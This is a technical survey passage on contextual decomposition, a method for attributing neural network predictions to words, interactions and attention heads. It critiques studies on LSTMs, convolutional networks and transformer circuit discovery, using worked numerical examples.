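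Another approach is to test the scores on artificial data in which the feature that determines the class is in a known place. Baer's *xaitimesynth* (2026) provides software that generates time series of this kind. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used similar data, with a single unbroken feature in each series. This keeps the test simple, but a method could pass it even if it can't handle two distant inputs that change each other's effect, as "not" and "good" can.

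Subject-verb agreement offers a way to test scores on real text, because the subject is known to determine the correct verb form. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, took natural sentences in which the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and measured how much of the positive score fell on the verb's subject. This test assumes that a model that picks the right verb has relied on the subject. Jumelet and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this, since the biases in their LSTM favoured singular verbs whatever the subject was.

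Relevance propagation has spread beyond LSTMs. *MambaLRP* (2024) extended it to state-space models, a newer family of networks that also read a sequence step by step. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applied it to models of gene activity and chose the propagation rules for each model by testing which combination was most faithful. This is a sensible way to choose rules, but a high score on the same test is weaker evidence because the rules were picked to do well on it. The same concern applies to contextual decomposition, where Murdoch and colleagues put the bias first because it improved their results.

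*FlyHack* (2026) measured the effect of replacing each of 604 connections, one at a time, in a model of the fly's visual system. The explanation methods it tested ranked the important connections highly whichever baseline they used, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the kind of replacement the method was set up to estimate. Contextual decomposition isn't set up to estimate any replacement, so there is more reason to trust the order of its scores than their sizes.

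## Can the method measure how words combine?

Contextual decomposition can score a phrase, but a phrase's score doesn't show how much of it comes from the words working together. To find out, we score two sets of words together and subtract their separate scores:

$$I(A, B) = s(A \cup B) - s(A) - s(B)$$

Here $s(A)$ is the in-focus score of the words in $A$, and $I$ is the interaction score, which is zero when the two contributions simply add. Computing each interaction score takes three runs of the recursion.

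In the one-unit network with inputs 1 and −1, the words score 0.157 and −0.075 separately, and together they account for the whole output, −0.0002. The interaction score is therefore

$$-0.0002 - 0.157 + 0.075 \approx -0.082.$$

This recovers the three products that contain both words, which the separate scores leave out. These products count as in focus only when both words are in focus. The final tanh and the output gate then shrink their total from −0.269 to −0.082. The total is negative because word two lowers the gates on word one's positive content, and word one raises the input gate on word two's negative content.

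Contextual decomposition can focus on words with gaps between them, so *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* is wrong that the method doesn't apply to general sets of words. Its other criticism, that the method doesn't detect interactions, is fair in one respect, because the user has to choose which sets to compare, and even a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs.

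### The negation test

Murdoch and colleagues used interaction scores to check whether their treebank LSTM had learned negation. The treebank divides each review into a binary tree of phrases with human ratings. They searched the training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that had a negation word near the start of the first branch and a positive or negative phrase as the second branch. They used 11 negation words, including "not", "never", "lacks" and "remotely". Because the ratings were noisy, they also accepted some phrases whose second branch merely contained a positive or negative phrase.

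The interaction score for each example was the score of the whole phrase minus the scores of the negation word and the phrase it negated. Each example was a positive negation, such as "isn't a bad film", or a negative one, such as "isn't very interesting", depending on the treebank's rating of the whole phrase. If the LSTM had learned negation, the interaction scores should be positive for positive negations and negative for negative ones.

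Contextual decomposition clearly separated the two kinds of negation. The interaction scores for both lay towards the outer edges of the distribution for all phrases of fewer than five words, so these interactions were unusually strong. Of the four older methods, only occlusion could be compared, because the others score a phrase by adding up the scores of its words, which makes every interaction zero. Occlusion found some of the negations, but its score distributions for the two kinds overlapped around zero.

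The evidence consists of plots, without a count of the phrases or a measure of separation like the 0.74 that Murdoch and colleagues reported for long phrases. The plotted phrases also came from reviews the LSTM had trained on, so the test doesn't show how well it handles new negations.

The formula also reverses the sign of occlusion's interactions. In the invented "not very good" table, "not" scores −0.5 alone, "good" scores +2 and "not good" scores −1.5, which gives an interaction of −3. When occlusion is applied to the text "not good", removing "not" gives it a score of −3.5, removing "good" gives −1, and removing both gives −1.5, so the formula gives −1.5 + 3.5 + 1 = +3. The sign flips because removing either word destroys the interaction, so each word's score includes it. The phrase's score includes it only once, but the formula subtracts it twice. Murdoch and colleagues don't mention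 correcting for this. The reversal wouldn't change how much the two distributions overlap, but it matters to anyone who reads the sign of an occlusion interaction.

Even when its sign is right, a positive interaction can come from overlap between words rather than negation. Tsang and colleagues give the example of "bad" and "awful" in the same review. Together the words are negative, but their interaction is positive because the second adds less when the first is already there. "Not" and "bad" can both be negative by themselves, so some of the positive interaction in "isn't a bad film" may also be overlap. Overlap is a harder explanation to apply to the negative negations, so they are the more convincing half of the test.

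### Growing phrases from single words

Even a short sentence has far more phrases than anyone wants to read. Singh and colleagues therefore developed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which selects phrases and arranges them in a tree. For text, it works as follows:

1. Score each word separately and put all the words in a queue, with the highest score first.
2. Take the highest-ranked words or phrases out of the queue and add them to the tree.
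3. Extend each of them by one neighbouring word, on either side. Put the longer phrases in the queue, ranked by their own score minus the score of the phrase they grew from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree covers every word.

The setting $k$, which is 90 for text, controls how many phrases leave the queue at once. Singh and colleagues describe it as a percentage of the highest score but use it as a percentile in their pseudocode.

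Their illustrated tree for "not very good" has the three words in the bottom row, "very good" above them and the whole phrase at the top. With the invented scores from the first table, the algorithm adds "good" to the tree first, at +2. "Very good" then enters the queue at 3 − 2 = +1, ahead of "very" at 0 and "not" at −0.5, so it joins the tree next.

But these are scores for the positive class, and the model's prediction is negative. Scores for the negative class have the opposite signs. With those scores, the printed algorithm selects "not", then "not very", then the whole phrase, and never selects "very good". Ranking phrases by the absolute value of the change would produce the illustrated tree for both classes.

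The ranking also differs from the interaction score used in the negation test, because step 3 subtracts the score of the original phrase but not that of the added word. Suppose "great" scores +2, "plot" scores 0, and "great plot" scores +2. The words don't interact, but growing "plot" into "great plot" gives a ranking score of 2. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) defines the interaction score as the combined group's score minus those of the original groups, which would subtract the scores of both words. The printed algorithm can therefore favour a phrase just because the added word has a high score on its own.

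### A misclassified review

Singh and colleagues used a tree to diagnose why a treebank LSTM, which had 86.2% accuracy, misclassified a negative review as positive. The reviewer praises "a great ensemble cast" but complains that it can't "lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The tree correctly showed the first phrase as positive and the second, including its "n't", as negative, but the score became positive when the two were joined. They suggest that the LSTM had learned a mistaken positive interaction between the phrases.

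The tree shows that the error didn't arise because the LSTM misclassified either phrase, but it doesn't establish an interaction. If the praise scored +3 and the complaint −2, the total would be +1 without any interaction, and the LSTM would have given too much weight to the cast. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to subtract both phrases' scores from the joint score.

### The study with 11 students

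Singh and colleagues also tested whether the trees helped people judge a model. They showed explanations from two models to 11 graduate students at their university, who had all taken a machine-learning class, and asked them to pick the more accurate model. For film reviews, the weaker model was a copy of the LSTM with 25% of its weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%.

Each question showed two reviews, one that only the first model had classified correctly and one that only the second had, so the students couldn't just choose whichever model was right. They answered three questions for each of four methods: ACD, plain contextual decomposition, integrated gradients and occlusion. They then did the same with handwritten digits and photographs, making 36 comparisons each.

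On film reviews, only ACD and plain contextual decomposition helped people pick the better text model more often than guessing would. ACD was significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not significantly better than plain contextual decomposition. This supports the scores that both methods share, but gives little evidence that ACD's tree helped people choose.

The study is too small to support much more than that. Each method received only 33 answers on film reviews, so guessing alone could easily produce anything from 33% to 67% correct. The uncertainty is larger still because three answers from the same student aren't fully independent. All the answers concerned the same three sets of examples, which Singh and colleagues had chosen because the models disagreed strongly. Using the same examples for every method made the comparison fairer, but a student could remember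 an example from an earlier question. A network with shuffled weights may also make stranger mistakes than an ordinary weak model, and these are easier to spot.

In a second task, the students ranked the four explanations by how much each made them trust the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than the other three on reviews and photographs. However, the task used only correct predictions by the better model, so it did not test whether ACD's trees would make people suspicious of a wrong prediction.

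### Decompositional interdependence

Saphra and Lopez used interactions to study grammar in a language model. Their measure, decompositional interdependence (DI), applies the same subtraction to the in-focus parts of the hidden state and divides by the size of the joint part:

$$DI(A, B) = \frac{\lVert \beta_{A \cup B} - (\beta_A + \beta_B) \rVert}{\lVert \beta_{A \cup B} \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so DI measures the strength of an interaction but not its direction. A value of 0 means the two parts add up exactly. For each pair, Saphra and Lopez used the hidden state at the later word, before more words could weaken the traces of either word.

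They expected DI to be higher for words that are closely connected by grammar. Grammatical, or syntactic, distance is the number of links between two words in a diagram that connects each word to the one it depends on. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the".

Their model was a one-layer LSTM with 400 units, trained on Wikipedia text. They measured DI on English sentences with annotated grammar. Words close together had higher DI and also tend to be grammatically related, so Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs the same number of words apart. They also separated word classes that readily accept new members, such as nouns, from closed ones, such as prepositions. In both groups, average DI generally fell as syntactic distance grew, most clearly for words far apart in the sentence.

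This is reasonable evidence that the LSTM's interactions follow grammar to some extent, since the model never received grammatical labels. But it is a correlation between averages, so it can't show that the model uses those interactions to predict the next word. Other properties of word pairs, such as how often they occur together, could also account for part of the correlation.

### When the joint part is close to zero

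DI can become very large because the joint part is close to zero, even when the interaction is not strong. In the one-unit network, the two words nearly cancel, so the joint part is only −0.0002. The interaction is −0.082, and dividing it by the joint part gives a DI of about 440. If the second input is −0.9 instead of −1, the interaction hardly changes, at −0.081, but the joint part becomes 0.010 and DI falls to about 8.

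A value this extreme is unlikely in a real LSTM because hundreds of elements would all have to cancel at once. But partial cancellation is enough to inflate DI, and a few inflated pairs can raise an average. A median would be less sensitive to them. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would also show whether DI is high because the interaction is strong or because the joint part is weak.

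A later measure avoids this problem. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra, Saphra and colleagues, 2025) calculated interactions by removing words from the input, then divided each interaction by the size of the model's full output. It studied GPT-2, a transformer that predicts the next word, and BERT, which fills in missing words. In both models, pairs of words within idioms interacted more than other pairs. Interactions were also stronger in fixed expressions whose words change meaning, such as "close call", than in those whose words keep their meaning, such as "near miss".

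The link with grammar was much weaker. In GPT-2, interactions weakened as syntactic distance grew, but the correlations were only about −0.05 to −0.09, which is hard to reconcile with the "strong correlation" claimed in the introduction. BERT's correlations were mixed. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, had reported the opposite contrast, with a stronger link to grammar in BERT than in GPT-2. Among other changes, the later version cut texts to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 50. Because the finding reversed between two versions of one study, such small correlations need replication before they can support a claim about how a type of model handles grammar.

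### "Either", "or" and the words between

Saphra and Lopez also wanted to know how an LSTM learns connections between distant words. It might learn the link between "either" and "or" directly, whatever comes between them, or it might first learn short phrases such as "Socrates is mortal" and then build the longer pattern on top of them.

To compare these possibilities, they made an artificial corpus of one million symbols, most of them drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. They inserted 1,000 examples of a rule in which an opening symbol, standing for "either", is followed a fixed number of symbols later by a closing symbol, standing for "or". The symbols in between formed a sequence taken from a list of 100. In the familiar version of the corpus, each of these sequences also appeared 1,000 times outside the rule, so that the LSTM could memorise it. In the unfamiliar version, the sequences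 appeared only inside the rule.

LSTMs trained on the familiar version learned to predict the closing symbol faster than those trained on the unfamiliar version when the test used the same sequences as training. When the test used new random sequences, only the LSTMs trained on the unfamiliar version learned to predict it. Familiar phrases therefore helped the LSTM learn the rule quickly but left it dependent on those phrases.

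The LSTM may have learned faster for a reason other than building on phrases. An LSTM learns from its prediction errors, and a memorised sequence produces few of them, so the errors at the closing symbol have relatively more influence on training. Saphra and Lopez confirmed that the familiar sequences produced smaller error signals. They used contextual decomposition to test whether the LSTM had also combined the opening symbol with the sequence after it.

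When only the opening symbol was in focus, the in-focus part predicted the closing symbol, even on the new random sequences. This began earlier in training for the familiar version. That version also had much higher DI between the opening symbol and the sequence, and this DI rose during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the LSTM had learned the link but had tied it to the familiar phrases, and that LSTMs build long patterns from short ones.

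The behavioural results support the second half of this conclusion, because the model needed the familiar phrases to predict correctly. The claim that it had also learned the link between the opening and closing symbols depends on the sorting rule. The 2018 rule retains a word's stored content at the forget gate's default rate, so the in-focus part could still predict the closing symbol even if the new random sequences had erased the opening symbol from the network's memory.

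A simpler test would be to replace the opening symbol with a random one and check whether the model's probability for the closing symbol changes. If it doesn't change on new sequences, the link isn't affecting the model's predictions there, whatever the in-focus part predicts.

### An interaction in the model, or in the rule?

The one-unit network makes it possible to separate the interaction from the convention used to measure it. This table scores the same two words in the same network in five ways:

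| Scoring rule | Word one | Word two | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 rule | 0.157 | −0.075 | −0.0002 | −0.082 |
| 2018 rule, output gate divided | 0.265 | −0.057 | −0.0002 | −0.208 |
| Main 2019 rule, output gate whole | 0.098 | −0.098 | −0.0002 | 0 |
| Main 2019 rule, output gate divided | 0.165 | −0.074 | −0.0002 | −0.091 |
| Network run on each word alone | 0.291 | −0.054 | −0.0002 | −0.237 |

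The last row shows the interaction measured without splitting anything, and the 2018 rule captures only about a third of it. The 2019 rule of Jumelet and colleagues, with the output gate left unsplit, captures none of it, because it assigns every shared product to one word or the other. DI would be 0 under that rule, compared with about 440 under the 2018 rule.

A score from the 2018 rule therefore reflects products that the LSTM computes, but its size depends on the rule. A score of zero doesn't show that two words act independently.

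The shares cause a less obvious problem. Suppose two words contribute $a$ and $b$ to the input of a tanh, and everything else contributes $r$. Putting the two-term share formula into the interaction score and collecting terms gives

$$\begin{aligned} I = {} & \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(a+b) - \tanh(a) - \tanh(b)\big] \\ & - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(a+b+r) - \tanh(a+r) - \tanh(b+r) + \tanh(r)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

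The first bracket is the interaction of the two words alone, and the second is their interaction with the rest of the input present. The score is half the difference between the brackets, though one might expect their average. The minus sign has the same cause as the reversal in occlusion, because half of each share is an occlusion score, which measures the effect of adding the phrase to the rest of the input.

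If $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $r$ is 0, the words interact, since tanh(2) is 0.964 and twice tanh(1) is 1.523. But the interaction score is zero because the two brackets are equal. With $a$ and $b$ still 1 and $r$ at −1, the words don't interact in the actual context, because the second bracket is zero, but the score is −0.280. Interaction scores are therefore more informative about gates multiplying content than about words sharing a single tanh or sigmoid.

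Other interaction measures depend on conventions too. Jumelet and Zuidema trained an LSTM to recognise correctly matched brackets and checked whether each measure gave its highest scores to matching pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores get about 0.5, one Shapley-based measure got 0.555 when zeros replaced the missing brackets and 1.000 on the same network when brackets of the other type replaced them. Contextual decomposition has a zero baseline built into its shares, so the same test could show how much that baseline matters.

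Four runs of the network give a direct check on any particular pair of words: one on the original text, one with only the first word replaced, one with only the second replaced, and one with both replaced. Adding the first and last outputs and subtracting the other two gives the interaction in that sentence, with the correct sign. Plausible replacement words are safer than zeros, and repeating the check with several of them would show how much the result depends on the replacements.

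## Does the method work beyond the LSTM, and is it still used?

Contextual decomposition works beyond the LSTM and is still used. It needs only a rule for each kind of layer that takes an input already split in two and gives the layer's output split in two. Researchers have written such rules for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and for transformers. Two projects from 2026 use the transformer version to study parts of the network rather than to score phrases.

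### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer slides a small window over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Because the sum is linear, the method can add up the in-focus and out-of-focus inputs separately and needs a rule only for assigning the bias. Most convolutional networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a region.

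Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, stayed close to the LSTM rules. They split the ReLU output using the averaged shares and assigned the bias's share to the out-of-focus part. For max-pooling, they kept both parts from the position with the largest total, because the maxima of the two parts taken separately might not add up to that total. For example, if one position splits into 5 and −4 and another into 1 and 2, the largest total is 3, but the separate maxima, 5 and 2, add up to 7.

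Their networks read words letter by letter and predicted grammatical features in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish. In the Spanish "económicas", the "a" contributed most to the label "feminine" and the "s" to "plural". As a check, they trained a network on words with an artificial letter added at the front. When that letter appeared in every singular word and no plural one, it always got the highest score. When it was equally common in both, other letters scored higher. This is a fair test with a known answer, but an easy one, because a single letter was enough to predict the label.

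Singh and colleagues independently started from similar rules, but found that they worked badly on VGG-16, a deep network for classifying photographs. They made two changes. The first concerns each layer's bias, $b$. If $p$ and $q$ are the in-focus and out-of-focus inputs after multiplication by the layer's weights, the new rule divides the bias in proportion to their absolute sizes:

$$\beta = p + \frac{|p|}{|p| + |q|}\, b, \qquad \gamma = q + \frac{|q|}{|p| + |q|}\, b$$

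If the in-focus input is 3, the out-of-focus input −1 and the bias 0.8, the in-focus part gets three quarters of the bias and becomes 3.6, while the out-of-focus part gets the rest and becomes −0.8.

The second change drops the averaged shares for ReLU. With $p$ and $q$ now standing for the two parts that enter ReLU, the new rule applies ReLU to the in-focus part alone and assigns the remainder to the other part:

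$$\beta = \text{ReLU}(p), \qquad \gamma = \text{ReLU}(p + q) - \text{ReLU}(p)$$

This amounts to always adding the in-focus part first. The difference shows when the two inputs have opposite signs:

| In-focus input | Out-of-focus input | ReLU output | Averaged shares (β, γ) | In-focus part first (β, γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 2, −1 | 3, −2 |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 1 |

Under the new rule, an image patch that only suppresses a unit gets zero at that unit instead of a negative score. The rest of the image also affects the in-focus part much less, and only through how the bias is divided and which positions max-pooling selects.

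Singh and colleagues dropped the averaged shares because these produced extremely large scores in areas that should not have affected the prediction. Dividing the bias also made the heat maps less noisy. The evidence for both changes is a visual comparison of a few heat maps, and neither change had much effect on their smaller networks for digits and film reviews. This evidence is therefore not a strong reason to abandon averaged shares in an LSTM.

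With the new rules, the researchers found that VGG-16 recognised a hockey puck partly by the player's skates. They also altered images of digits slightly so that a network misclassified them, and compared the order in which agglomerative contextual decomposition selected the pixels before and after. The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76, depending on the attack, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 when they used occlusion to calculate the scores. The researchers see this stability as a strength, but the attacks changed the predictions, and an explanation that hardly changes may not show why.

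### Training a network to ignore a feature

The in-focus part can be used in training as well as for explanation. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), which adds a penalty when specified features get the wrong scores. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_c y_{i,c} \log f_\theta(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \big\rVert_1.$$

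The first sum is the usual loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. In the second sum, $S$ runs over the groups of features that the user wants to control, and $e_{i,S}$ is the score each group should have, which is zero if the network should ignore it. The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. Rieger and colleagues also convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which is not shown in the printed formula.

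The forward pass can compute β alongside the prediction, so penalising β during training needs only the usual backward pass. Penalising a gradient-based explanation requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes more time and memory.

For the text experiment, they planted misleading words in the training reviews of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and trained an LSTM with and without the penalty. The planted words gave away the label in training but not in the test:

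| Planted words | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "text" in positive reviews, "video" in negative ones | 56.6 | 75.4 |
| "the" in one class, "a" in the other | 57.8 | 68.2 |
| "she" in positive reviews, "he" in negative ones | 64.2 | 78.0 |

The pronouns occurred in about 2% of the training reviews, so the last row covers only test reviews that contain them. All three improvements are large, but part of the problem remains. Singh and colleagues' LSTM, from the same public code, reached 86.2% on the treebank without planted words.

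A word can have a low score and still affect the LSTM's prediction. The in-focus part leaves out the word's products with other words, so training could reduce the penalty by moving the word's influence into the gates. The better test accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than the lower scores. The experiment also didn't include an obvious alternative for text, deleting known misleading words before training.

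Such features are harder to delete from images. Among 21,654 pictures of skin lesions, about half of the benign ones contained coloured patches and none of the cancerous ones did. On test images without patches, the penalty raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched images out of training raised it to 0.59, so most of the gain didn't require an explanation method.

The method most clearly outperformed other penalties on a task with coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the test set inverted the colours. Penalising the scores of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%. Two gradient-based penalties did no better than the 10% expected from guessing. On an easier task, where a grey patch in the corner revealed the digit, all three penalties reached at least 97%.

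The target can also be nonzero. In a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Rieger and colleagues trained the network to give race more importance, so that it could learn how other features differ between groups. Among people who did not reoffend, the proportion wrongly classed as high-risk fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Hiding race from the network instead left the gap almost as wide, at 44% and 23%.

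### How transformers are split

Contextual decomposition can also be used on transformers, although some guides say it can't. Jin and colleagues ran it on BERT in 2019, and *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version for transformers called CD-T.

A transformer combines information from different words through attention heads. At each position $i$, a head computes a weighted sum of value vectors $v_j$ from the positions it can read:

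$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ come from comparing a "query" vector at position $i$ with a "key" vector at each position $j$, and a softmax makes them add up to 1. Hsu and colleagues split the values but leave the weights whole:

$$\beta_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, \beta^v_j, \qquad \gamma_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, \gamma^v_j$$

They could have split the weights too, but found the simpler rule reliable and easier to implement. This rule resembles the main 2019 rule for LSTMs, which gives most of the credit to the content and little to the gates. Suppose "good" has a value of 2, and "not" raises the weight on "good" from 0.3 to 0.7. The contribution of "good" rises from 0.6 to 1.4, and the rule credits none of the increase to "not".

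Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, need only the rules for linear layers and activation functions. Hsu and colleagues return to the averaged shares in these layers, despite the trouble with them in deep image networks.

Layer normalisation is harder to decompose. It subtracts the mean of a vector's elements and divides by their standard deviation, so every element affects every other, and the paper gives no rule for it. One natural solution is to subtract each part's own mean and divide both parts by the standard deviation of the whole vector. Take the vector (5, 1), split into an in-focus part (2, 0) and an out-of-focus part (3, 1). The whole vector has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so the output is (1, −1), and each part contributes (0.5, −0.5). If the in-focus part were normalised alone, it would be (1, −1), twice as large. With this rule the parts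 still sum exactly to the output, but the rest of the text can change the size of the in-focus part, as it can when an LSTM's output gate is left whole. A full layer also has a learned bias, which has to be allocated between the parts as in any other layer.

### From words to attention heads

CD-T can put a component of the network in focus instead of a word, which makes it useful for finding circuits, small sets of components that account for most of a particular behaviour. For an attention head, the in-focus part is its output on the current text minus its average output over a reference set, and the average is the out-of-focus part. A head that produces the same output for every text therefore scores zero, even if the network couldn't work without it.

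The search starts at the logits and works backwards:

1. Put one head in focus and carry the split forward to the target, which is the logits at first.
2. Score the head by the average absolute value of the in-focus part at the target.
3. Do the same for every earlier head and keep those with the highest scores.
4. Make these heads the new targets and repeat, until no earlier heads are left.

CD-T needs one run per attention head. Path patching, an established alternative, needs two because it changes a head's output, records the effect on the target, and then runs the network again with the altered target. On a BERT model that read pathology reports for prostate cancer, finding one level of a circuit took 1 hour 52 minutes with CD-T and 3 hours 37 minutes with path patching. The CD-T circuit had 30 heads, each at a particular position in the text, and recovered 46.0% of the correct class's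 logit. The path patching circuit had 18 such heads and recovered 41.9%, while random circuits recovered about 1%. The difference between 46.0% and 41.9% means little because the circuits differ in size and a ratio of logits changes if every logit shifts by the same amount.

The revised paper, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. It tested CD-T on three tasks for which researchers had already worked out circuits by hand:

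- **Indirect objects:** after "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary".
- **Later years:** given the year a war began, GPT-2 small should predict a later year for its end.
- **Code comments:** a four-layer transformer should predict the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

CD-T's ranking agreed closely with the manual circuits, with an average ROC AUC of 97%. ROC AUC is the probability that a head from the manual circuit ranks above one from outside it, so a random ranking would get 50%. CD-T took seconds, compared with hours for ACDC, an automated method that removes connections one by one and checks whether performance falls.

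A manual circuit can be incomplete, so agreement with it is indirect evidence. Hsu and colleagues also measured how the network performed with only the selected heads active. On the years task, their circuit was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the full model. On code comments, it was right on only 57% of the examples that the full model got right, about the same as the manual circuit's 54%. An extended version of the manual circuit reached 66%.

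According to the appendix, when the two parts of a number have opposite signs, the program sets one part to zero and gives the other the total, to avoid numerical problems. This changes what the scores mean. In the one-unit LSTM, it would replace 0.157 and −0.158 with zero and −0.0002. The sum would stay exact, but the scores would no longer show the two opposing influences, which contextual decomposition is otherwise unusually good at showing.

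### Uses and tests in 2026

CD-T is one of six methods fully supported by *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for finding, testing and using circuits. It runs on several families of language models, including GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The library's rules for some newer components, such as Llama's gated feed-forward layers, are approximations.

Seth and colleagues compared the six methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The three whose names begin with EAP estimate each connection's effect from gradients. IBCircuit learns which components it can switch off. The researchers replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from an altered sentence for the first column of scores, and set it to zero for the second. A score of 1 means the circuit preserved the full model's behaviour.

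| Method | Outside replaced | Outside set to zero | Known heads found (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 67 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 33 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 | 25 |

CD-T was the fastest, and its circuit preserved the behaviour well, but its top 15 components included twelve feed-forward layers and none of the 15 attention heads in the standard account of this task. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 97% agreement in the earlier paper, because that paper ranked only attention heads and kept every feed-forward layer active, whereas CircuitKIT ranks both kinds of component together.

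The reference point may matter too. For this task, Hsu and colleagues took their averages from sentences with random names, so the in-focus part consisted mostly of information about which person was which. CircuitKIT's version needs no altered sentences to find a circuit. Without that contrast, components that are active in any text may rank higher. The comparison used one random seed and made every method select the same number of components, which put ACDC at a disadvantage. It shows that a circuit can preserve a behaviour without matching the known mechanism, but it doesn't settle which method is best.

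Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, used CD-T to decide which heads to retrain when adapting a sentiment classifier from Indonesian to related languages with little labelled text. Ordinary reviews have no obvious altered versions, so they took the averages from equal numbers of reviews with each label. They also replaced the unsigned score, which can't distinguish a head that supports the correct label from one that opposes it. For a head's direct effect on the logits, the new score is

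$$R = \beta(y_{\text{correct}}) - \text{average of } \beta(y) \text{ over the other labels}.$$

The method selected about 63 of the 512 heads in a Llama model. Replacing their outputs with averages lowered accuracy on Indonesian reviews by 52.8%, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen other heads lowered it by 14.1%. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter. The sign of a head's score is less reliable. In a larger Llama model, removing heads with negative scores, which should work against the correct label, lowered accuracy by 31.3%.

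Retraining only the selected heads and the normalisation layers changed about 2.4% of the parameters that full retraining would. The resulting models did about as well in the new languages as fully retrained ones and kept more of their Indonesian ability. But retraining heads from outside the circuit sometimes gave equal accuracy in the new languages, so a head's importance before retraining doesn't reliably predict how useful it is to retrain.

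For LSTMs, the code from 2018 to 2020 is still the natural starting point: INK Lab's for phrases and diagnnose for single words.

### Newer recurrent networks

Recurrent networks have also changed since 2018. Two well-known designs are xLSTM, a revision of the LSTM from 2024, and Mamba, a state-space model from 2023. Both still multiply the old memory by one factor and add new content multiplied by another, so much of the LSTM recursion would carry over:

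| Step for an LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Add the current word to one side | Same | Same |
| Divide the gates into shares | Also needs shares for exponential gates | Needs shares for the factors that control the memory |
| Multiply out and sort the products | Same | Same |
| Divide the tanh of the memory | Needs a rule for dividing by a running normaliser instead | Not needed, because the layer reads the memory linearly |
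| Multiply by the output gate | Same | Similar, with a gate from a parallel branch |

In Mamba and in one of xLSTM's two cell types, the gates don't depend on the layer's previous hidden state. Within a layer, β therefore can't feed back into later gates, though earlier words can still influence those gates through the layers below.

The share formula works for an exponential, but gives more extreme results than for a sigmoid. If two words each add 2 to the input of an exponential gate, the gate is $e^4$ = 54.6. Either word alone would give $e^2$ = 7.4. The averaged share is 26.8 for each word, and the remaining 1 is the gate's value at zero. Most of each word's share therefore exists only because the other word is there.

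Leaving the gates whole would avoid this. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the factors for the old memory and the new content $u_t$, the in-focus memory in either design would be

$$\beta^c_t = a_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + b_t \odot u^\beta_t,$$

where $u^\beta_t$ is the in-focus part of the new content. Within one layer, this is the unrolled sum that Levy and colleagues wrote for the LSTM, restricted to the words in focus. It is exact and easy to compute but, like the earlier cell decomposition, it gives words no credit for what they do through the gates.
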